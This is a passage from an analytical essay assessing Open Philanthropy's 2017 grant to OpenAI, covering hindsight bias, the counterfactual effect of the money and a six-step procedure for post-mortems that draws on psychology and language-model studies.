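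He made a better argument in his replies to readers. Either the money was a lot for OpenAI, and the grant would expand an organisation he thought harmful, or it was a little, and the real harm came from the endorsement. Open Philanthropy addresses neither problem on its page. A reviewer should take this objection the most seriously of those raised in 2017, because it didn't depend on knowing the future.

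### Was the grant plainly bad in advance?

In May 2024 Stephen Fowler argued on LessWrong that nobody involved in recommending the grant should have any part in future AI safety decisions. He wrote that OpenAI was clearly failing to give safety proper priority, and that this had been the default outcome because people and companies rarely turn down huge profits and power. He also wrote that decision-makers who face no repercussions have no personal stake in the outcome. When asked, he confirmed that he thought the grant was so obviously bad beforehand that people should think much less of everyone who made it.

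Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, replied that Open Philanthropy hadn't justified the grant as a way to make OpenAI go faster or better. Showing that OpenAI was bad therefore wouldn't show that the grant was bad.

He was right about the logic. OpenAI's conduct by 2024 is evidence about how the grant turned out, but it is only weak evidence about whether the decision was sound, because OpenAI would have existed anyway and could easily have disappointed after a sound grant too. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of disappointment was 70% after a sound grant and 80% after an unsound one. A reviewer who began 70% confident that the decision was sound should then drop to about 67%.

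Fowler could have made his argument about the default outcome in 2017, since everyone knew then that money tempts people. When one reader objected that OpenAI was a non-profit at the time, Fowler answered that non-profits can also amass wealth and that a small private group still controlled this one. That is a fair reason to have expected trouble, but not to have been certain of it. Hindsight probably explains why he claimed that trouble was always going to happen, rather than that it could well happen.

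If OpenAI was likely to go wrong, a seat on its board was worth more, as long as a director could do something about it. So Fowler also needs to show that a director couldn't have done much.

Fowler called the grant's effect on governance underwhelming, citing the board's failure to get rid of Altman. Shlegeris replied that traders on prediction markets had thought it plausible that Altman would stay out after the board fired him, and that if he had, Fowler wouldn't be calling the effect underwhelming. This is a good test for outcome bias because it changes the outcome but not the 2017 decision. Fowler moved slightly towards Shlegeris's view, but answered that Open Philanthropy had much better information about OpenAI than the average trader on Manifold, where people bet with play money.

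The market odds are weak evidence for either of them. They date from November 2023, so nobody could have consulted them in 2017, and they were about whether Altman would return, not whether his absence would have made AI safer. The grant is also only loosely linked to the vote. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who used to work at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. No published document shows that he recommended her, though people have guessed that he did.

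A stronger argument that directors had little power is that they relied on management for information. Toner claimed later that month that Altman had withheld information from the board for years (Fortune, 2024). Her account comes from one side of a bitter dispute, but a funder could have considered in 2017 that any part-time director depends on management in this way.

The grant page settled two smaller disputes in the thread. Fowler had complained that Open Philanthropy took seriously the idea of giving everyone access to very powerful AI. Somebody quoted the paragraph in which Open Philanthropy said it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on this, and Fowler accepted that he had probably misread a polite way of playing the idea down. Another reader challenged Shlegeris by quoting the line that general support would probably be beneficial on its own. Open Philanthropy evidently did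 think that giving OpenAI more money was good, even if that wasn't its main reason for the grant.

Fowler also named other uses for $30 million, such as funding an organisation the size of MIRI for about ten years. A critic ought to name alternatives, and he said these weren't necessarily the best ones. But Open Philanthropy was generally reluctant to provide too large a share of any group's budget, and gave this as one reason OpenAI could take more money than a small safety organisation. To show that an alternative was better than the grant, a critic would have to address that concern or show that it was mistaken.

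His call for repercussions is an argument about incentives. Even if it's right, it can't help to establish that the grant was bad.

### What would have happened without the money

The most detailed account of the counterfactual is in forum comments by someone who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky. The commenter was very probably Dustin Moskovitz, although some copies of the thread show the comments as anonymous. The commenter mentions having been on the board of Vicarious, and Seedtable, a start-up database, appears to list Moskovitz as a board member there. InfluenceWatch reports that Good Ventures, part of a group of organisations that Moskovitz founded with his wife, led Vicarious's $15 million funding round in 2012.

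Open Philanthropy wrote on the 2017 page that it didn't know enough about Vicarious to judge it confidently. It did not list among its disclosed relationships that its main donors had invested in the company, or that one of them had apparently been a director. This is a minor concern, and there may be an innocent explanation, since directors often can't share what they know and the dates of his board service are unclear. But Vicarious was one of only three organisations Open Philanthropy named as candidates.

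Moskovitz is surely right to put the chance that OpenAI wouldn't have started at "effectively 0%", but few careful critics claim otherwise. They ask what difference the money made at the margin, which depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was about $32 million. The grant's $10 million a year was almost a third of that, far more than Hoffman's 3%. A reader of his second post had already pointed out that the $1 billion was only pledged and that OpenAI might have had much less in the bank.

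One forum user compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has, say, a 1% chance of a win, meaning a model impressive enough to attract a huge investment. The chance of at least one win in n draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and the grant pays for 30 extra draws.

| Other money OpenAI could really have used | Chance of a winner without the grant | Chance with the grant | Increase in percentage points |
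|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 26.0% | 45.3% | 19.3 |
| $100 million | 63.4% | 72.9% | 9.5 |
| $300 million | 95.1% | 96.4% | 1.3 |
| $1 billion | 99.996% | 99.997% | 0.001 |

The 1% is made up, but the table shows how much the grant's effect depends on the pledges. The grant hardly affected OpenAI's chances if it could have drawn on the whole billion, but mattered a good deal if it could have raised only $100 million.

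Moskovitz called this a bad analogy. At Vicarious, he had seen investors fund the company because they liked its story and it had met some smaller milestones, so a laboratory without a breakthrough could still raise funds at a lower valuation. He thought the grant had mainly delayed OpenAI's next fundraising and its for-profit company, and he even hoped that taking part had slowed things down. That's possible, but the grant also paid for research in the meantime, and nobody has shown which effect was larger.

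Another participant asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it could raise money on better terms elsewhere. Moskovitz replied that young organisations often give seats to major backers, and that Altman's attitude had been "we'd love to have you. no worries if not". If the messages support his account, this is good evidence that OpenAI wasn't desperate for the money. But it also supports Hoffman's argument, because the less OpenAI needed the money, the more likely it is that Open Philanthropy's name was part of the attraction, although Altman may simply have wanted Karnofsky's advice.

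Open Philanthropy's endorsement may have mattered more than its money. One defender of the grant guessed that people motivated by effective altruism had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, and that the money had a tiny effect. He didn't think the grant was responsible for most of them being there. But if it accounted for even 5% of an 18-month speed-up, it brought advanced AI forward by almost a month. This estimate rests on several guesses, but it is still more relevant than whether OpenAI would have existed without the grant.

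There is even less evidence about what the board seat achieved. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. Another forum user remembered an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the grant had led to good changes that she couldn't describe for confidentiality reasons. A second-hand memory of unnamed benefits is weak evidence that the grant helped, but given the confidentiality, the lack of public examples isn't strong evidence that there were no benefits.

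### Verdicts that followed the news

Patel (2023) asked Karnofsky about the grant in *Holden Karnofsky*, an interview published that January, five weeks after ChatGPT launched. Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress was bad, all else equal, but he didn't accept that OpenAI was a negative force and called the question "highly debatable". He also distinguished the grant from the company, since much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions.

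It is hard to tell how good he thought the grant was. In the transcript that people quote on forums, he says he doesn't look back on it "as one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". He was firmly endorsing the grant if "don't" is a transcription error, but he may have been placing it somewhere in the middle if the transcript is accurate. One reader concluded that he was very uncertain. Anyone who wants to use the sentence should listen to the recording first and remember that he was judging his own decision about a company that competes with his wife's.

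Other people's verdicts on the grant changed with the news. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of its computing power on alignment over four years, and one forum user thought the grant had now proved worthwhile. Another replied that computing power for training was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 total would be less than 0.1% of its total in 2027.

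On 18 November 2023, the day after the board fired Altman, someone wrote that the grant still seemed like a good bet, but worried that Altman might return and remove the directors who cared about safety. Within days Altman was back and three of the four directors who had voted against him were off the board. Fowler condemned the grant in May 2024, the same month OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to get the computing power.

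Nothing about the decision of March 2017 changed between those dates. More news that affects how people judge the grant may still come. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has since appointed Christiano to its board. A supporter could call that a late success for the 2017 strategy, but that claim would need the same scrutiny as Fowler's claim about Altman's return.

### Did Open Philanthropy rush?

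OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy to ask about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the much broader grant. Its staff then visited OpenAI, talked to its leaders, and consulted their own technical advisers and several other organisations, including safety groups and AI laboratories. The decision shows some of the signs of rush from the earlier checklist but not others.

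| Sign | What Open Philanthropy published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | The dates of the first approach and the final decision |
| Options | DeepMind and Vicarious as other possible partners | A smaller grant, or one restricted to safety research |
| Missing facts | Visits and conversations with leaders | How much of the $1 billion OpenAI had received |
| Dissent | Talks with safety groups and other laboratories | Who they were and whether anyone objected |
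| Reversible steps | Payments spread over three years | Whether Open Philanthropy could stop after the first |
| Plans for failure | A remark that disagreements wouldn't be surprising | What Karnofsky would do if OpenAI changed course |

The most telling gap in Open Philanthropy's published reasoning is why it didn't make the safety research grant that OpenAI originally asked about. That grant would have carried less risk of speeding up other AI work. But it might have come without a board seat, and OpenAI could have responded by spending less of its own money on safety, so Open Philanthropy may have had good reasons to prefer the larger deal. It didn't publish those reasons, and wrote only that it would be "prohibitively difficult" to communicate its full thinking about the size of the grant.

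These gaps aren't evidence of haste. Moskovitz's messages date from 2016, so the discussions began at least a couple of months before the announcement, and Altman's relaxed attitude doesn't suggest a deadline. The belief about 20 years wouldn't have created a deadline either. A 50% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, spread evenly over that period, is a risk of about 0.2% per month, which is far too small to justify skipping a month of enquiry.

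### The review that nobody has found

The grant's three-year term ended in 2020. A forum user later searched Open Philanthropy's website and the forum for the promised review, found none, and asked about it. The only person who answered didn't point to a review, but suggested that OpenAI had become much less cost-effective to fund once it set up a for-profit company in 2019 and could raise money elsewhere.

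That would explain why there was no second grant. The user had taken the lack of one as a sign that Open Philanthropy no longer saw OpenAI as a positive force, but funders also stop giving when a grantee has found richer backers. The two reasons look the same in the public database of grants.

Open Philanthropy hadn't strictly promised to publish anything. It had written that it "currently" planned an in-depth review to consider renewal, so the staff may have felt no need for one if nobody wanted to renew, or they may have done one privately. Still, this was its largest grant in the field, and its three follow-up questions are close to the ones people now argue about. 2020 would have been an especially good time to write down answers, because it was after OpenAI's change of structure but before ChatGPT, Karnofsky's departure from the board and the firing of Altman.

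### Findings, and what could change them

Some of the harm was of a foreseeable kind. Within weeks, Hoffman had described the risk that people would take the grant as an endorsement, and the temptation of profit was common knowledge. The sequence of events that made the grant notorious was much harder to foresee, and Fowler's thread contains no prediction of it from March 2017 or earlier. One participant said he had publicly opposed working with the laboratories since 2018 because their incentives would defeat the effort. Even if he finds those comments, he made them a year too late to warn Open Philanthropy. The internal write-up could change this finding, because staff could record forecasts in it. If they gave a high probability that OpenAI would put profit first, that would show that Open Philanthropy saw the danger and went ahead.

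The central idea was a reasonable bet. OpenAI would exist with or without the grant, it had a fair chance of becoming very important, and few other opportunities offered a say in how such a laboratory was run. But judging by the written record, Open Philanthropy managed the risks poorly. It relied on advisers who worked for the grantee, didn't discuss the harm that extra money or its own reputation might do, and gave no sign that it had secured the seat beyond Karnofsky's time on the board. That last criticism might not hold if the grant agreement gave Open Philanthropy the right to name his successor. Notes from the talks with safety groups might show that it had considered the other objections and had good answers.

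Little evidence supports blaming urgency. Open Philanthropy thought AI might arrive within 20 years, and this affected which organisation it wanted to influence and how much it was willing to pay. Nothing public suggests that the belief shortened the enquiry. If one of the 2016 messages that Moskovitz reread argued for closing the deal quickly because AI was coming soon, the urgency explanation would be much more plausible, but somebody would still have to show that a longer enquiry would have led to a different grant.

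The follow-up was the weakest part, as far as outsiders can tell, and this criticism doesn't depend on how OpenAI turned out. Open Philanthropy asked sensible questions but has published no review that answers them. A private review from 2020, or notes from the yearly ones, would make the verdict considerably more favorable. Until one appears, the 80,000 Hours (2018) interview with Karnofsky is worth checking for his view of the partnership at the time. It came out in February 2018, less than a year after he joined the board, so anything he said about OpenAI there is better evidence of his early view than what he told Patel five years later.

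## How to run a post-mortem that limits these biases

If Open Philanthropy wrote its missing review of the OpenAI grant now, the reviewers would already know about ChatGPT and the fight over Sam Altman. Warning them about hindsight bias would hardly help. Pohl and Hell (1996) fully explained the bias to their participants and tested them more than once, but the bias didn't shrink. Fischhoff's students did little better when he told them to ignore the endings they had read.

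### Explaining how it could have ended differently

A more promising method is to have people explain how things could have turned out differently. Slovic and Fischhoff tried this in their 1977 study of scientific experiments. People who had learned a result were more confident than others that it would occur again. Having to explain how the experiment could have come out the other way reduced this difference but didn't eliminate it.

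Arkes and three colleagues (1988) gave 194 neuropsychologists a patient's case history and three possible diagnoses. Some estimated the probability of each diagnosis without knowing the answer. Others learned the answer and gave the estimates they thought they would have made without it. Among those who knew the answer, fewer showed hindsight bias if they had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might be right.

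Listing too many alternatives can make hindsight bias worse. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) used Fischhoff's story about the British and the Gurkhas, and asked people who knew the result to list ways the war could have gone differently. People who had to list ten showed more hindsight bias, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding that many as a sign that the war could hardly have ended any other way. Asking for one good reason for each of two or three outcomes is closer to what worked for Arkes. A reviewer of the OpenAI grant might write down one reason why OpenAI could have stayed a small non-profit and one reason why it could have run out of money by 2020.

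Seeing two endings side by side also helps. Kneer and Skoczeń (2023) asked people to judge someone who took a risk that ended either badly or harmlessly. When each person saw only one ending, the bad one raised ratings of probability, negligence, blame and punishment by more than 0.46 standard deviations, even though participants had written down their own probability estimates just before learning the ending. When people saw both endings, the effect on negligence fell to 0.26 and the effect on probability was smaller still, but blame and punishment still depended more heavily on the ending. So an earlier estimate gives a reviewer little protection, and it is easier to judge fairly what someone could have known than what they deserve.

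### The judgement people make last

*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) tested whether people can recover a fair judgement after making a biased one. Ninety participants recruited from psychology courses each read two short scenarios, such as one about researchers treating a hurricane with a chemical. For one scenario, they saw the ending, estimated how likely it had been, and then estimated it again on a page that left the ending out. For the other, they made the estimate without the ending first and then with it. About two weeks later, 64 of them rated both scenarios again with no ending on the page.

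| Order | First estimate | Second estimate, straight afterwards | Third estimate, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending shown first | 58.9% (ending shown) | 49.2% (ending removed) | 54.2% |
| Ending shown second | 49.8% (no ending yet) | 62.8% (ending shown) | 63.2% |

Participants showed hindsight bias even after the researchers had described it to them. The bias almost disappeared when the ending was removed from the page and the instructions asked people to try to ignore it. Two weeks later, people who had made their last judgement under these conditions still showed less bias, by about 9 points or 0.34 standard deviations.

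Some of the bias had come back, though. For scenarios that participants hadn't seen before, the average estimate was 43%, well below 54%. Psychology students who have just learned what a foresight answer looks like may also be good at giving one. Participants who claimed to remember their earlier answers exactly gave the highest estimates, about 68%, so a reviewer's confident memory shouldn't be reassuring. Still, the method takes almost no effort. After reading about the result, a reviewer can put it away, rate the decision again from the original documents, and make that the last judgement before a break.

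### Hiding the result from reviewers

Reviewers can't be biased by an outcome they never learn. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury, and wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one.

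A case summary can reveal the outcome even after the explicit statement of it is deleted. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examined the case descriptions that researchers use to test medical AI systems. Language models found the diagnosis much more easily from these descriptions than from a reconstruction of what the hospital had recorded when the patient arrived. The wording still revealed the diagnosis when the name of the disease was removed. Some of the difference may come from useful details that the reconstruction lacked, such as the doctor's notes on arrival. But a grant summary written after the grant failed could easily have the same flaw, since the writer will probably have kept the facts that fit the failure.

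Reviewers can't be kept from knowing the outcome of a well-known decision, because even the original documents will reveal which case it is. A reviewer who reads that a foundation offered $30 million to a non-profit AI laboratory, and would get a board seat, will recognise OpenAI even if the names are changed. Removing the size of the grant and the board seat would remove much of what the reviewer has to judge. A bright outsider might not recognise the case, but also wouldn't know whether Open Philanthropy's view of DeepMind was reasonable.

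Blind review suits the hundreds of ordinary grants that nobody outside the foundation remembers. Reviewers can rate each file, then guess what happened and say whether they recognised the grantee. The organiser can then set aside the ratings of anyone who recognised the grantee. A small panel can't measure how well this has worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting hindsight bias of the average size that Guilbault and colleagues found, a review would need about 100 people who knew the result and 100 who didn't.

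### Models that have read nothing after a certain date

A language model trained only on documents from 2016 or earlier should contain no information about how the OpenAI grant turned out, so it could serve as a reviewer without hindsight.

Much of the work on such models comes from finance, where an ordinary model can appear to forecast share prices because its training data already include reports of them. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of training data that include both a company's loan announcement and later articles about the jump in its share price. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of models built to avoid this, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes versions that can answer questions in a chat. Other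 researchers have used much older text. Talkie, one of the largest of these models, has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on text published before 1930, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

Later knowledge can still get into a model trained on old documents. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM from books and records that were supposed to end in 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and modern editors' notes, but the library catalogue sometimes dated a journal by the year it began, so some later volumes were included. The researchers traced the model's knowledge of Czechoslovakia's founding in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to volumes like these. Teaching a model to chat can also add later knowledge, because developers normally use example answers written by present-day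 people or AI models. Luo and colleagues instead limited the example answers to words from the old documents.

They then asked several models about historical events from before and after each model's cutoff. The table uses their more lenient scoring, which accepts an answer that adds correct information even if it gets the year wrong.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events it could describe | Later events it could describe |
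|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie (chat version) | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (the version with more chat training) | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (chat version) | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The low scores in the last column don't rule out larger leaks, because a model with a poor memory will fail to recall many of the leaked events. If Talkie recalls leaked events as well as the events it was meant to learn, a score of 0.9% suggests that about 1.7% of the later events got in (0.9 ÷ 53.3). The same calculation for TypewriterLM gives about 3%. These figures are rough, since a model can sometimes add a correct detail by guessing. For a model with a 2016 cutoff, a more likely leak is a web page that carries an old date but was edited years later.

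The models' limited ability is a bigger obstacle than leakage. Luo and colleagues report that the largest models with yearly cutoffs have 4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Talkie answered 56% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a modern model less than a third of its size. There is little reason to trust a model this weak to tell a good grant from a bad one.

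A date-limited model might help with the smaller task of comparing possible outcomes. Luo and colleagues measured how improbable a description of an event was under each model. A reviewer could describe four possible futures for OpenAI in similar language and compare the probabilities that a 2016 model assigns to them. Nobody seems to have tried this on a funding decision, and the wording could easily affect the probabilities more than the events do.

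### Asking an ordinary model to forget

Current models are far more capable than older ones, but telling one to pretend that it is 2017 probably won't remove all of its hindsight. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar instruction on nine models with 477 forecasting questions. The models did much better on questions that had resolved before their training ended, and telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of that advantage. The instruction removed 91% of it for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data cover elections and wars so heavily. The best-known AI decisions have also had heavy coverage, so the instruction may work poorly for them too.

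To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. The model whose training data covered that period had a Brier score of 0.136, against 0.204 for the other, though the two did about equally well on questions neither could have seen. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later facts, so a reviewer couldn't have caught the leak by reading it.

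For obscure decisions, giving a new copy of the model a file without the result works better than telling it to ignore the result. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to decide on things like loan applications. When they told it to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender, its answers moved further from the ones it gave when it really didn't know. A copy that never received those details couldn't use them. The study didn't test knowledge of outcomes, but the same reasoning should apply as long as the result isn't in the model's training data.

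Ordinary models can also show something like outcome bias. In *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), 11 current models read an account of an AI agent that sensibly picked the more reliable of two tools but had bad luck. Each model wrote a lesson from the episode. A new session of the same model then read that lesson, along with both tools' records, and chose a tool for the next run. It chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. The effect was clear in six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. In the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, it was small, if there was one.

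Some of those choices were defensible. Half of the records left open the possibility that the good tool had developed a fault, and most of the effect came from that half. The rate fell to 7.5% when Nakayashiki told the models to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand, and to 3.1% with a neutral instruction that let the writer say that nothing needed to change. Human reviewers should have that option too, since a post-mortem with no recommendations can look like a waste of time.

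### Answering for the process or for the result

People who expect a review may decide differently. They may have to answer for how they decided (process accountability) or for what happened (outcome accountability). Process accountability seems fairer when luck matters, and early research suggested that it also led to better decisions. Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people who had backed a failing product put less extra money into it if they expected someone to judge their reasoning. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to an audience that cares about accuracy and process and hasn't made its own views known.

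A later study by Chang, Atanasov, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) complicates this. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Forecasters who answered for their results were more accurate than those who answered for their process, and their lead grew over time. The process group was better at sharing knowledge that helped others. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the results group.

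A foundation could hold staff accountable for results on the short-term forecasts in their grant files, where there are hundreds to score, and for process on the large decisions. The forecasters answered many questions and learned the results within months, so their case doesn't justify judging the OpenAI grant by its result.

Process accountability fails when people learn to produce the paperwork without doing the thinking. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) called this danger "mindless conformity" and the matching danger of outcome accountability "reckless deviation". Surgical checklists may be an example of the first. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when staff began using a checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths across 101 Ontario hospitals after the province required one. Staff may have ticked the boxes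 without having the conversations the checklist calls for, although Ontario's death rate was only about 0.7% to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

A reviewer can check whether the process affects decisions by asking when it last changed one. If a foundation has recorded the strongest objection to each of its last forty grants but has never cancelled, delayed or shrunk a grant because of one, recording objections is probably a formality.

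### The dispute over blameless reviews

Google, Etsy and other software companies write "blameless" post-mortems when their systems fail. These reviews describe what people knew and did, and look for changes to the system that would prevent a repeat, without finding anyone at fault. Supporters argue that people who fear punishment hide information, and then nobody learns from the failure. American aviation works partly on this principle. Since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a NASA program have usually been able to avoid a penalty.

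Amy Edmondson (1996) studied eight hospital units and found that those with better leadership and teamwork recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there felt safer admitting them. Eight units is a small sample, and she didn't assign nurses to more or less forgiving managers. Still, her finding is a good reason not to assume that the AI safety organisation with the most published mistakes is the worst.

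Critics can reply that blameless post-mortems depend on an employer's authority, which nobody has over the AI safety movement. Google can require its engineers to attend, and it can inspect their logs, order repairs and deal separately with an engineer who is persistently careless. Protection from blame also makes most sense for a junior engineer who typed the wrong command. Foundation leaders who declare a review of their own decision blameless are mostly protecting themselves.

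Some findings should also affect who makes future decisions. Stephen Fowler went too far when he demanded this based on one grant, but the principle is reasonable. If the same person skipped the same check in five decisions, or hid a conflict of interest, leaving their name out of the review would withhold what donors most need to know.

Organisations can meet some of these objections by separating the investigation from decisions about consequences for the people involved. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of civil lawsuits for damages, and the NASA scheme doesn't protect criminal acts. A foundation could hire an outsider to establish the facts and leave questions about people's jobs to its board. The separation will be imperfect, because the board will read the report and everyone in a small field will know who "the programme officer" is.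 So a foundation can reasonably promise not to punish people for volunteering their mistakes, but it shouldn't promise that a review will never affect their careers.

### A procedure in six steps

This order is for reviewers who already know the result, as most will. Some steps have experimental support, but nobody seems to have tested all six together.

1. Fix the questions. Before opening the files, write down the three questions about foreseeability, soundness and urgency separately. Choose a cut-off date and say what evidence would count for each answer. This step rests on practice in courts and in science, where researchers often register their questions before collecting data.

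2. Rebuild the dated record. Use original documents instead of later summaries, and release them to the reviewers in date order. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes a test of medical AI systems that supports this. When the systems received a complete patient record, 28% of their tagged failures were claims that the evidence available at the time didn't support, compared with 15% when the evidence arrived step by step. Each item had a random code, so a system that cited an item too early gave itself away, and a human panel could use the same trick. The experimental support comes from AI systems, so for human reviewers this step rests mainly on practice.

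3. Judge before discussing results. Each reviewer works alone, gives one reason for each of two other endings, and then rates the decision with the result off the page. Keep earlier verdicts out of the file too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that previous scores can sway AI models that grade work, and that a warning didn't help in the one case tested. Only when the ratings are in should the panel discuss what the result reveals about missing facts, and it should record any change as a separate rating. This step has the best experimental support, from Arkes, Salmen and their colleagues, though none of their participants had followed a case in the news for years.

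4. Include comparable successes. Have the same people rate a few decisions of similar size and type that turned out well, using the same form. The organiser should choose them by a rule, such as the next three grants above $5 million, because a reviewer who picks them by hand can make any decision look careful or careless. The support here is statistical reasoning about failures, and no experiment has shown that it makes post-mortems more accurate.

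5. Invite the deciders' reply. They may know about a phone call that left no trace. Meguerdichian, Trottier and colleagues (2024), in *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, describe a trainee who doesn't start chest compressions in a simulated emergency. The instructor assumes ignorance, but the trainee may have felt a pulse because the dummy was faulty. Ask for documents before recollections, since the deciders know the result too, and publish their reply beside the findings. This step rests on practice, including the authors' 15 years of experience.

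6. Publish confidence levels. Give each of the three answers its own probability and name the document that would change it. A verdict on soundness may never resolve, but a reviewer can make predictions that do, for example that there is a 70% chance the internal file mentions no smaller grant. If the file comes out, anyone can score the reviewer. This step rests on practice borrowed from forecasting, and it is only useful if someone keeps the scores.
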